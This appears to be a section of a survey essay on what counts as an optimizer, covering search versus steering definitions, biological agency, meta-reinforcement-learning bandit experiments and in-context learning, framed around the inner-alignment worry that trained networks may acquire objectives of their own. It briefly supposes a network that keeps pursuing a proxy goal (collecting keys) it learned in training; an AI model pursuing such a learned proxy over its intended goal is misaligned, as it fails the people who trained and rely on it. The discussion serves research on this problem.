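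The argument is weaker for larger problems. A table that covers every 100-bit input needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries, which no network could store. A circuit of reasonable size could still reproduce a searching agent's choices if its gates carried out the steps of the search, but then it is hard to deny that the circuit searches too. The table would be smaller than such a circuit only if the search took an enormous number of steps. So a network that matched a planner across a very wide range of situations probably couldn't do it by memory alone.

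A network could also use a method somewhere between search and a lookup table. Demski lists a series of methods that runs from brute-force search through heuristic search, Newton's method, calculus and decision trees to plain lookup tables. Newton's method repeatedly improves a guess, while calculus can find the lowest point of a curve without trying any other point. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* notes that it is very hard to say whether most networks meet the 2019 definition, and *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the same work as that definition, concedes that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. So there will often be no yes-or-no answer to whether a network searches, even though a tree search does differ from a lookup table.

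### The case for counting steering

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by what a physical system tends to do. An optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of configurations, called the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. If something disturbs the system on the way, it still reaches the target set as long as the disturbance doesn't push it out of the basin.

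Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess of 1 and repeats

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

until the slope is almost zero. Someone who interrupts the program and changes x from 1.2 to 3 will delay the answer without altering it, whereas overwriting a variable in most programs causes an error or a crash. The basin does have edges. If the intruder changes x to −1, the same code settles on −√2.

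A building site behaves similarly. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day, and the house still ends up matching the plans. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing, and even one cut at the base may send up a new trunk. The bottle cap fails the test because water that escapes doesn't go back in, so the target set (water inside the bottle) is no smaller than the basin.

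Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides clearly in this way, but a tree does not. Retargetability is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target while leaving it just as effective. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no similarly small change would make a ball roll to a different valley.

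In *Selection vs Control* (2019), written in response to the 2019 definition, Demski argues that "optimization" covers two different activities. A selection process, such as gradient descent or natural selection, can produce many candidates, get feedback on each, and output only the best. A controller takes a single path through the world, and every action on the way counts. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and compute its course from a formula, without comparing any alternatives. Under the search definition, the missile would then have no goal, even though it represents the target and reasons about how to reach it.

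Joar Skalse, who helped write the 2019 definition, draws a similar distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"*. A computer running a linear programming solver is an optimizer because it solves an optimization problem, while a human is one because humans reliably push their surroundings in some direction. A solver can be very powerful in the first sense even if its only effect on the world is to print a number.

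The idea that a system's goals can be recognized from how it recovers from disturbance is much older than machine learning. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that goal-directed behaviour can reach the same end under many different conditions and by different routes. Ernest Nagel later defended a similar criterion in "Teleology Revisited" (1977). Both called this property "plasticity", but biologists use the word for traits that vary with the environment. Human body temperature, for example, stays close to 37 °C in hot and cold weather. Its reaction norm is nearly flat, so a biologist would say that it shows almost no plasticity, but it is plastic in Braithwaite's sense because the body keeps it stable by sweating and shivering. In the rest of this section, "plasticity" has only its biological meaning.

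### A thermostat, a bacterium and a plant

The two definitions classify some standard cases as follows.

| System | Search definition | Steering definition |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No |
| Marble settling in a bowl of honey | No | Yes, weakly |
| Thermostat with its heater | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming toward food | Probably not | Yes |
| Plant growing out of shade | No | Yes |
| Complete table of tic-tac-toe moves | No | Yes |
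| Chess program that looks ahead | Yes | Yes |

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns up the heating when the room is too cold. In a simplified version, each step closes a fixed fraction k of the gap between the temperature T and the setting T*:

T ← T + k(T* − T)

If the setting is 20 °C, the room starts at 12 °C and k is 1/4, the gap shrinks from 8 degrees to 6, then 4.5, then about 3.4. Opening a window widens the gap, and the heating closes it again. The thermostat doesn't search through alternatives, so it isn't an optimizer under the search definition, although the dial does represent a target. Demski points out that the dial isn't essential. In a more complicated controller with many sensors, the target might depend on how all the parts work together, with no single part that represents it.

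A marble settling to the bottom of a bowl of honey follows much the same equation, with x for its distance from the centre:

x ← x + k(0 − x)

The marble also returns if somebody nudges it, so Flint's definition counts the marble and bowl as an optimizing system. Flint accepts this and places the marble at the weak end of a scale with a determined robot at the other end. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the correction could vary independently. In the bowl, the nudge itself determines the force that brings the marble back, whereas in the room somebody has to connect the thermometer to the heater and could have connected it differently. A thermostat, unlike the marble, can also do other jobs. A comment on John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) mentions Daniel Dennett's related observation that the same thermostat could control the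 water level in a tub or the speed of a car.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. While it swims, it compares the current concentration of certain nutrients with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, it puts off the next tumble. Suppose the cell can swim only up or down the nutrient gradient, at speed v, and that its runs last τ₊ seconds on average when it is going up and τ₋ when it is going down. Its average speed up the gradient is

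v(τ₊ − τ₋)/(τ₊ + τ₋)

If the cell swims at 20 micrometres per second and its runs average 1.5 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down, it drifts toward the food at 4 micrometres per second. It does this from almost anywhere in the gradient, so it is steering toward a target.

Whether a bacterium searches depends on what we count as a search. We can break a decision into three steps: proposing options, promoting some over others, and acting. A reaction is the limiting case, with only one option. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by repeating a reaction. The bacterium does a little more, because it proposes new directions by tumbling at random and uses its chemical memory to promote the ones that are working. A bubble in boiling water also wanders upward and grows, but it doesn't evaluate anything.

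The bacterium makes its comparisons in the water, however, and the 2019 definition requires an internal search. Wentworth's paper on the two locations of search explains the difference with a pile of rocks. Someone may want the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They could test the rocks one at a time on a balance, discarding each one that is too heavy or lighter than the best so far. Or they could weigh every rock, type the weights into a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on the numbers. The spreadsheet can also be used to answer later questions, such as which rocks add up to ten kilograms, and it can be made before anyone knows what those questions will be. A bacterium that has climbed one gradient, by contrast, has learned nothing that would help it plan a route through another. This difference is a good reason to care about internal search in particular.

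*E. coli* also raises a problem for the steering definition. It swims toward some chemicals that its receptors detect but its metabolism can't use. If an observer had watched it only among nutrients, both food and receptor activity would fit as its target. An observer can tell from convergence that a system has a target, but often can't tell what the target is. The same ambiguity would arise with Hubinger and colleagues' red door if the door's colour never changed.

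Many plants grow taller when other plants crowd them. Leaves absorb most red light but reflect or transmit much of the far-red, so the light that reaches a plant from or through its neighbours contains less red relative to far-red. The plant detects the change and lengthens its stem. Hubinger and colleagues would call this a pre-selected heuristic, and nothing in it resembles a comparison of options. But the growth is part of a feedback loop, because as the stem rises above the neighbours, the light changes back and the extra growth slows. *Daphnia*'s helmet growth is also a plastic response, but it doesn't remove the fish scent that triggers it. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, which have no explicit target but considerable success in complicated surroundings. Like the other two systems, the plant can respond wrongly when its signal is misleading. A far-red lamp in an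 open field will make it grow tall for no benefit.

The bandit network plainly steers to some extent. Demski classes bandit problems as control, even though the arms never change, because every pull has consequences. If someone deleted a few results from the network's record, it would presumably still settle on the better arm. A larger disturbance might prevent that. Suppose the network has won 32 of 40 pulls on the left arm and 3 of 10 on the right, and someone then secretly swaps the arms. A network that always preferred the arm with the higher average would never switch. After 50 more pulls of the left arm at the new rate of 0.3, that arm's average would still be about 47/90, or 0.52, against 0.3 for the right. Wang and colleagues' machines never changed partway through, so training did not reward the network for coping with a swap. Its basin of attraction is therefore probably wide for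 errors in the record and narrow for changes in the machine, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to make it an optimizer.

### What each definition gets wrong

Critics of the search definition mostly object that it is too narrow. It excludes the missile and may exclude humans, since nobody has found a part of the brain that stores an objective function which the rest of the brain maximizes. Inner alignment also seems able to fail without search. For example, a small network rewarded for opening chests in a world where keys are scarce might learn to go to the nearest key. In a world full of keys, it might keep collecting them long after it had enough, without comparing any plans. The definition may also be too broad. A network that solved for √2 internally, as one step in a longer calculation, would contain a search with an objective, but that search would be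 harmless.

The steering definition can count trivial systems as optimizers. A metal bar with one hot end moves reliably toward an even temperature. *Defining optimization* calls such cases boring optimization, because people usually reserve the word "optimization" for something surprising or impressive. How powerful an optimizer appears can also depend on how an observer describes the system. A program that keeps setting one variable to zero has a small target and a larger basin. If it does the same for a thousand more variables, the basin becomes enormous while the target remains a single point, so the program looks like a far more powerful optimizer even though its task is just as trivial. Demski acknowledges a similar problem with controllers. A controller takes only one path, so measuring its power requires deciding which other paths it might have taken.

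Some things that look like optimization don't fit Flint's definition. A program that finds the minimum of a curve by algebra, in one step, doesn't move toward the answer from a range of starting points. A machine built to keep a chess set in its current position, but not to restore it after a disturbance, has a target set no smaller than its basin. A traveller who always wants to go faster has no final state to reach, so a scale of better and worse outcomes would describe this goal more naturally than a target set does.

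Richard Ngo objected that Demski's broad category, which includes anything that steers effectively toward an objective, covers every highly competent policy. "Inner optimizer" would then mean no more than "capable network". In response, Demski proposed excluding systems that are totally myopic, meaning roughly that they optimize only their current answer, but admitted being unsure how to define this. A question-answering system, for example, could give excellent answers without steering the world toward any outcome over time. The amendment seems broadly right, and it would keep the bandit network in the category, since that network gives up early payouts to do better later.

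A more basic difficulty with using Flint's definition for inner optimizers is that it applies to whole systems, such as a network together with the machine it is playing. Flint argues that it is often a mistake to ask which part is doing the optimizing, and gives the example of a person trying to get rich. The person's liver is necessary, but it would be odd to call it an optimizer of income. This view suits such cases, but the inner alignment problem concerns the network's own objective, and we can't determine whether the network has one using a definition that doesn't assign optimization to parts. Duality and retargetability help here. If a small change inside the network redirected the whole system to a new target without making it less effective, that would be a good reason to locate the target in the network.

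Eliezer Yudkowsky's May 2026 wording of the reference entry *Optimization* combines both ideas by defining an optimization process as one that moves the world into otherwise improbable states by searching for actions that it predicts will lead there. This definition excludes the marble, the bubble and the thermostat. It avoids most of the false positives, but it again excludes the systems that the search definition excludes.

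### The dispute over biological agency

Biologists and philosophers have a similar debate about whether organisms are agents. *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) describes two general approaches. An architectural approach looks for the internal organization that makes action possible, while a behavioural approach relies on observation and interaction. The search definition is architectural, and the steering definition is mainly behavioural.

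In *Bridging the Explanatory Gaps* (2022), Sultan, Moczek and Walsh treat plasticity as evidence of agency. They argue that an organism that adjusts its development to its conditions takes an active part in producing its own traits, and that biology misses something if it describes only genes and selection. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024), Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé go further, holding that there is no life without agency because even basic life processes are activities of the organism itself. Both accounts would make plants agents, though Hubinger and colleagues deny that plants are trying to do anything.

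James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne reply in *Biological agency* (2025) that the idea is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. They interpret its defenders as claiming that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency, and they argue that the concept has no research programme. For the shade-avoiding plant, the objection would be that biologists already study its light receptors, growth hormones and the advantage of outgrowing its neighbours, and that calling the plant an agent suggests no further experiment.

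Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that such claims would need strong proof but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have "tilted at a broad target". The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) addresses a different objection, that organisms can't really have purposes because molecules have none. It points out that molecules have no emotions either, yet nobody concludes that emotions are an illusion. That is a fair answer to the claim that agency is impossible, but it doesn't show that any particular plant has agency or answer DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint about usefulness.

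Plasticity alone is weak evidence for agency, if agency involves goals. A fixed rule linking cue to trait fully explains *Daphnia*'s helmet. Feedback like the plant's is better evidence, because the response depends on its own effects. Even then, the direction may come partly from outside. Babcock and McShea (2024) argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that goal-directedness arises from fields external to the thing they direct, and they reserve agency for systems whose internal hierarchy lets them control themselves. A bacterium in a nutrient gradient fits the claim about external fields well, because without the gradient it swims at random even though its machinery is intact.

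Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, judge talk of goals by its usefulness. An explanation that mentions a goal may leave things out, but it can be shorter and easier to work with than a full account of the mechanism, and it can lead to hypotheses about how something functions. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, likewise want to test by experiment whether a system is goal-directed, and they give weight to whether the description leads to the discovery of new abilities. By this standard, the claim that a plant "aims" at sunlight would be useful if it led someone to block the stem's usual route and discover that the plant reaches the light by another.

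## An inner learning algorithm or conditioning on evidence: two readings of adaptation

The researchers who trained the bandit network described it as running a learning algorithm of its own, rather than as searching or steering. If they were right, training had put an optimization process inside the network. Critics replied that the network was only conditioning on its observations. The dispute goes back to a few small experiments from 2016 and 2018, and much of it took place in an online exchange in 2020.

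### The meta-reinforcement learning experiments

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a network with memory on many related reward tasks, so that it adapts to a new one with its weights frozen. In November 2016, the group behind the bandit network published one version, and Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) published another, *RL²*. *RL²* trained a similar recurrent network that could attempt each task several times. On every step, the network received the current observation, its last action, the reward, and a signal for the end of an attempt. Its memory carried over between attempts, and the researchers cleared it only when the task changed. Because the training algorithm rewarded the total over all the attempts, the network could gather information in an early attempt, even if that attempt earned less reward.

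On bandits with five arms and 100 pulls, this network collected 78.7 on average, against 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it did worse than the Gittins index, collecting 438.9 against 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index's performance, so the network was capable of a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found. On random decision problems with ten states and five actions, the network beat every hand-designed method when it had ten attempts but not when it had 100. In their largest test, the network navigated mazes by sight and used what it had found on earlier attempts to reach the target.

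One of Wang and colleagues' 2016 experiments shows that such a network can do more than repeat whatever has paid well. They built bandits with eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. Arm 11 never paid more than 1, but its payout identified the good arm, so that 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. A player who ignored arm 11 and tried the others until they found the good one would collect 11 on average. Starting with arm 11 would bring in an average of 0.55 from that pull and then 5 from each of the remaining four, or 20.55 in all. The trained network started with arm 11, treating its poor payout as useful information. But "pull arm 11, then pull the arm it indicates" is a short fixed rule, and following it hardly requires a learning algorithm.

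Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) turned the same design into a theory of the brain in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They proposed that dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, and that activity in the cortex then learns quickly within each task. In one simulation, their network played a two-armed bandit that alternated between stable periods and volatile ones, in which the odds kept changing. People playing this game give each new result more weight in volatile periods. In the usual formula

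v ← v + α(r − v)

v is the estimated value of an arm, r is the latest payout, and α is the learning rate. With its weights frozen, the network behaved as if α rose in volatile periods. Its effective learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 that the researchers had used to train the weights. About 37% of its units tracked the volatility, and when the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most closely, the network learned more slowly.

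This is good evidence that something in the network controlled how fast it adapted, but it doesn't favour either reading. When the odds keep changing, old results are less informative, so a player who weighed the evidence correctly would also rely more on recent ones.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists designed the two-step task to distinguish two kinds of decision-making. A model-free learner keeps a value for each action and adjusts it based on the reward that follows, without predicting what the action will lead to. A model-based learner knows what each action tends to lead to and plans by working through the consequences.

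In Wang and colleagues' version, the network first chose between two actions. Action 1 led to state X with probability 0.75 and otherwise to state Y, and action 2 reversed these probabilities. In each episode, one state gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other gave the same reward with probability 0.1. The network had to find out which state was more likely to give the reward.

Suppose the network takes action 1 at the start of an episode, lands in Y against the odds, and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner gives action 1 the credit and repeats it. A planner reasons that Y is probably the good state. The chance of this is now 0.9, so a visit to Y is worth

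0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and a visit to X is worth 0.18. Action 2 will therefore earn 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18, or 0.66, on average, while action 1 will earn only 0.34. The planner switches to action 2. The trained network switched as well, and its choices fitted the planner's pattern throughout, even though the algorithm that had trained it was model-free.

One participant in the 2020 exchange took this result as a sign of internal search, but a table with four entries can produce the same pattern: take action 1 after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and action 2 after a reward in Y or no reward in X. Wang and colleagues had already noted that a model-free system with a suitable representation of its situation could show the planner's pattern, and they suspected that their own network worked this way. In supplementary simulations for the 2018 paper, they compared several strategies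 on the task. One that used only the last result as a cue, much like the table, got less reward than the planner. Another kept track of which state was currently good, without planning, and got about as much reward as the planner, so success on the two-step task is weak evidence of planning.

### The case for an inner learner

Matthew Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind and helped write both of Wang's papers, said in an interview that the team had started with one learning algorithm and a second had emerged "out of thin air". Using reinforcement learning to train the weights of a system with memory on related tasks was enough to produce the second algorithm. The 2018 paper calls it a full-fledged reinforcement learning procedure because it balances exploration against exploitation, represents how valuable its situation is, and improves its choices as rewards come in.

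When a summary of the interview appeared on a forum for AI safety research in 2020, many readers took it as evidence that inner optimizers arise easily. Abram Demski suggested the name "mesa-learner" for a network that has acquired a general-purpose learning algorithm. Such a network needn't search through plans, but Demski considered it more worrying than a set of thermostat-like habits, because it can adapt to new situations and produce new behaviour.

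Demski offered two possible reasons why training might build a second reinforcement learning algorithm inside the first. If rewards are rare, an inner algorithm could speed up learning by giving itself more frequent feedback. It could also learn at a pace better suited to the task than the outer algorithm, whose learning rate may be too slow or too rigid.

Evan Hubinger added a third reason, about timing. The bandit network makes all 100 pulls on a machine before the training algorithm uses that episode to change its weights. If a good sixth pull depends on the results of the first five, the weight changes come too late to help, so the network itself must do any learning the sixth pull requires. Vladimir Mikulik, another of the researchers behind the 2019 definition of an inner optimizer, objected that some training algorithms update the weights after every step, and he expected networks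 trained this way to learn to adapt too. Hubinger replied that even those algorithms can only use the reward for an action the network has already taken, so the network must already have done any computation needed to choose that action well.

Mikulik accepted this but thought it proved very little, because "taking actions requires learning" might mean only that a good policy depends on what it observes. Mikulik asked the others to drop the word "learning" or reserve it for changes that optimization makes to the weights. Hubinger said the argument was deliberately vague so that it would cover any kind of responsiveness. Hubinger's example was language modelling, where a model has to infer from the prompt what a person is trying to do in order to predict what they will write next. Mikulik agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense, but pointed out that a task can require such learning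 without requiring an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

Mikulik seems to have been right about the limits of the argument from timing. It shows that the bandit network must carry information about its payouts in its activations, but not whether the network uses that information through a learning algorithm, something like a lookup table, or some other method.

### The case for conditioning on evidence

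Rohin Shah thought the experiments should have surprised nobody. Shah compared a network that uses past payouts to choose an arm to one that plays Pong and uses the ball's position to move its paddle, and considered both to be doing the same kind of thing. Standard theory already implies that when an agent can't observe everything relevant to its task, its best policy depends on the history of its observations. Shah thought people called the bandit network's behaviour a learning algorithm only because researchers had long studied bandits and used the word "learning" for the methods they designed to solve them.

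The comparison is imperfect because the Pong ball is on the screen, whereas the bandit network's current input doesn't show how good an arm is. The network has to estimate that from many payouts. A closer match would be a version of Pong in which the ball sometimes passed behind a wall and the player had to remember its path. Most people would call that remembering rather than learning, which supports Shah's point that dependence on the past is ordinary.

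Shah accepted the word "learning" and agreed that one could reasonably describe the network either as conditioning on observations or as running a separate learning algorithm. But Shah objected to treating the result as new information, because any intelligent system would have to adapt quickly without changes to its weights. Seeing a network do so is therefore almost no evidence of whether it searches internally. Hubinger, whose timing argument had seemed to support the other side, also thought the experiments weren't evidence about the networks' internal structure.

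Demski had originally called the experiments significant evidence that inner optimizers were common in existing systems, but then revised this to a small amount of evidence. Demski also became more worried about inner alignment. Demski had thought of inner optimizers as a freak event, but now saw a continuous range from simple adaptation to powerful learning, and no reason why larger systems should stop partway along it.

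Nevan Wichers made a more specific objection, which was that the network might be using a very simple heuristic. The simplest candidate is "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss. Its performance is easy to work out. On a machine whose arms pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, it leaves the better arm after a quarter of its pulls there and leaves the worse arm after three quarters. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time on the worse arm. Over 100 pulls, that gives a regret of about

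25 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 12.5

The network in Wang and colleagues' 2018 paper had a regret of roughly 4 or less on the same machine, so it wasn't using this rule.

Wichers's own example was a little better. It chooses the option with the highest reward over the last ten steps 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. On this machine, the random choices would lower the score by about 2.5, and any misjudgments would lower it further. The network's score does not clearly rule out a heuristic of this sort. According to a reply in the exchange, the networks had learned something better than a rule of thumb: how to keep a summary of the evidence that is sufficient for the best possible play.

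### One calculation, two descriptions

Suppose the bandit network has pulled arm A four times and won three, and has pulled arm B twice and won once. During training, every payout probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If an arm has won s times in n pulls, Bayes' rule makes each possible probability p plausible in proportion to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of p under these weights is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

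This gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67, for arm A and (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.5, for arm B. The estimate for A is below its observed success rate of 0.75 because four pulls aren't enough to fully outweigh the starting assumption.

Put this way, the network is conditioning on evidence. A fixed formula takes in the record and gives out two estimates. But we can get the same estimates by starting each arm at v = 0.5 and correcting v after every pull:

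v ← v + (r − v)/(n + 3)

where r is the new payout and n is the number of earlier pulls of that arm. If arm A's results were win, loss, win and win, its estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67. If arm B's were loss and win, its estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.33 and back to 0.5. This is the learning formula from the volatility experiment, with a learning rate that falls from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5 and so on. Described like this, the network is running a small reinforcement learning algorithm.

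The two formulas agree for every possible record, just as the shell-growing animal's two rules did. Looking inside the network might not show which formula it uses either. One network might store s and n while another stores v and n, but we can calculate s from v and n, because s = v(n + 2) − 1. The third and fourth views both describe this calculation correctly, so their dispute can't be about whether a network does it.

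The estimates still don't determine which arm to pull. The probability that arm B is better is 2/7. A player who always takes the higher estimate will pull A. Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, will pull B about 29% of the time. A network trained to keep payouts low would pull B every time.

A network could also choose A without estimating anything. Since (s + 1)/(n + 2) is larger for A exactly when

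(3 + 1)(2 + 2) > (1 + 1)(4 + 2)

it could compare 16 with 12 and never compute the value of either arm. If the first network assigns a value to each arm and picks the larger, it has compared two options by a criterion, which is a very small search. The second makes identical choices, but it is much less clear that it represents a value for anything.

### Bayes-optimal agents

Later work made the fourth view much more precise. An agent is Bayes-optimal if its actions give the highest expected total reward, given how common each kind of task is and what the agent has observed so far. Such an agent gives up some reward now when it expects the information it gains to increase later reward by more.

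Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explained why meta-training should produce such agents without anyone programming Bayes' rule into them. Among all the arms in training that have won three of their first four pulls, the next pull wins two times in three. A network penalized for bad predictions therefore does best by predicting 0.67. The same holds for every other record, so training pushes the network toward the Bayesian answer. The theory also predicts that, for a coin with an unknown bias, the network should remember the numbers of heads and tails but not their order, because the counts are all it needs to predict the next toss. When Ortega and colleagues trained a 20-cell network to predict coin tosses and mapped its memory states, the states formed a lattice much like the one a counting machine would produce.

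Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits with known optimal solutions, training ten networks on each. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. To compare the internals, the researchers tried to translate each system's memory states into the other's while preserving both the states and the outputs. Translating the networks' states into Bayes-optimal states worked very well, but the reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the networks retained more information than the tasks required. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state in a machine that counts heads and tails, but may lead to different states in a trained network.

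On the bandit tasks, even the memory states of untrained networks translated fairly well. A large random network tends to react differently to every history, so its memory contains the counts in some form even though it hasn't learned to use them. A match between memory states is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the match in outputs matters more. Mikulik and colleagues also warn that their findings depend on training finding the optimal policy, which it may not do on harder tasks.

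Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested whether removing the learning would change anything. They used a bandit in which one arm always paid 1 and the other always paid 0, with ten pulls per machine. An ordinary network with memory guessed on the first pull and was right from then on, so its total averaged 9.5. They then trained a second network, clearing its memory after every pull but telling it, from the second pull on, which machine it was playing. This network could not learn from its pulls, and it also averaged 9.5. The result was the same in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other.

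Alver and Precup concluded that a network's changing activations are a belief about which task it is facing. Their experiment shows that such a belief would be enough to explain the network's adaptation. But with only two possible tasks, a single informative result identifies the task, so the gradual improvement that people usually mean by learning could not appear. Their account does explain why, in other researchers' work, a network trained to walk a simulated ant robot forward couldn't walk it backward. Walking backward was not among the tasks that the network could form beliefs about.

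We can still hold the third view. Mikulik and colleagues write that a network with fixed weights and a changing memory can be seen as "an adaptive policy or an online learning algorithm". Ortega and colleagues, whose report also supplies the Bayesian theory, describe meta-learning as a search through possible algorithms for a new reinforcement learning algorithm. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that follows this research up to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, still divides Duan's method into an inner and an outer stage of learning. It describes the division as theoretical because there is only one network.

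The Bayesian account is also compatible with an agent having an objective. Standard meta-training produces agents that consider only expected reward, regardless of how risky an option is or how little they know about it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports changes to the training procedure that made agents sensitive to risk, or to their own lack of knowledge. Two agents with the same evidence can therefore make different choices because they were trained differently. Describing both only as "conditioned on evidence" would omit the difference that matters most for inner alignment.

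### Locating a task

Language models raise the same issue on a larger scale. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do some arithmetic after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. The blogger Nostalgebraist doubted that it was learning arithmetic from the examples, and thought it was more likely learning that the current text was about arithmetic and then using an ability it already had. In this account, the model uses the examples to locate a task among the many it learned in training.

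GPT-3 can recompute from its context anything that a memory would have held, so having no memory that lasts from one word to the next does not rule out an inner learner. In the bandit example, the counts would be the same whether a network stored them or recomputed them from the record.

Demski thought the distinction between learning a task and locating one was meaningful but unclear in borderline cases, such as literary parodies of Harry Potter. A model that writes one draws heavily on what it already knows, but it also does well at a new task after very little demonstration.

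The bandit network makes the distinction even harder to draw. Each machine it can meet is a pair of probabilities, or a point in a square, and each payout narrows down where that point lies. Narrowing down the machine in this way is task location, but it is also how every Bayesian learner works, since Bayes' rule can only shift belief among possibilities the learner allowed for at the start. The useful question is how many possibilities there are and how the network represents them.

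### From weather forecasting to general learning

Demski used a series of imaginary climates to show how ordinary prediction shades into learning. In the first, most days are sunny, and rain always lasts two days. A network trained on this weather will forecast a second rainy day after the first. It learned this pattern during training, and nobody would say it is learning anything new when it makes the forecast.

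In the second climate, a rainy day makes another one more likely. Suppose rain follows rain 70% of the time and follows sun 20% of the time. A single rainy day now raises the forecast chance of rain from 20% to 70%. The network only has to remember yesterday's weather to make this change, though the change might be described as one-shot learning.

In the third climate, rain becomes more likely the longer it has lasted. The network's forecasts in a rainy spell keep improving as its input includes more rainy days, even though its weights are frozen. People had cited the same kind of improvement as evidence of an inner learner.

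A variant of the third climate shows why it is so hard to draw a line here. Suppose that after r rainy days out of n, the chance of rain tomorrow is (r + 1)/(n + 2), the formula from the bandit example. Perhaps rain really does cause more rain, because wet ground feeds the clouds. Or perhaps each place has its own fixed chance of rain, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and one day has no effect on the next. These two worlds produce every sequence of weather with exactly the same probability. For rain, rain and sun, the first gives

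1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

and the second gives the average of p²(1 − p) over all values of p, which is also 1/12. The best forecaster is the same in both worlds. In the first it is applying a law of the weather that it already knows, and in the second it is learning about the local climate.

In Demski's last climate, the rules change over time. Sometimes rain and sun alternate, sometimes long spells of rain become more likely to end, and sometimes a pattern such as rain-rain-sun repeats for a while. A good forecaster has to work out which rule currently applies. Demski thought that at some level of complexity, training might find one general method of adaptation more easily than it could cover each rule separately, and that the result might count as an inner optimizer.

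Repeating patterns give a rough idea of when this could happen. There are 2,046 possible blocks of rain and sun up to 10 days long, and a network might store them all. There are more than two billion blocks up to 30 days long. A network that had to handle those would do better to try a cycle of one day, then two, then three, until one fits the record, and then continue the pattern. This procedure generates candidates and selects one by a criterion, so it would be a modest internal search, with a good fit to past weather as its objective.

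Shah leaned toward seeing the whole series as a continuous range, with differences of degree rather than kind. This is convincing for the forecasts, which change gradually from one climate to the next. It's less convincing for what goes on inside the network, because a stored list and a procedure for finding cycles are different kinds of mechanism, even if they produce the same forecasts for every pattern in the list. If no cycle in training had been longer than 30 days, the list would have no entry for a 40-day cycle, but the procedure could still find it.

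## Does the network choose from a stored repertoire or learn something new?

Researchers can use small transformers trained on simple numerical problems to test quite precisely whether a network relies on a stored list of answers or on a general procedure. They know every problem the network saw in training, and they can calculate how it would answer a new one if it used only the list or only the procedure. They have also worked out how a transformer could carry out a step of learning while its weights stay fixed.

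### A gradient step inside an attention layer

A transformer's attention layers let each position in the context draw on the others. For every position, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a key k, a value v and a query q. To update a position, it compares that position's query with all the keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match. Standard attention passes the matches through a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Linear attention leaves softmax out, so the update is simply

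Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

where kᵢ · q means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

Suppose the context contains N examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, followed by an input x_q with no answer. An ordinary learner could fit a linear model, y = Wx, by gradient descent on the squared error:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

One step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

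If W starts at zero, the term in brackets is just −yᵢ, and after one step the model predicts

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

This is linear attention, with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues introduced this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), where they wrote out the weights that produce it.

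Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and a query of 3. With η = 0.4, the layer returns

(0.4/2) × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

which is correct. But this learning rate happens to suit these examples. If the second example were (3, 6), the same layer would return 0.2 × (6 + 54), or 12, because a step that is the right size for small inputs overshoots on larger ones.

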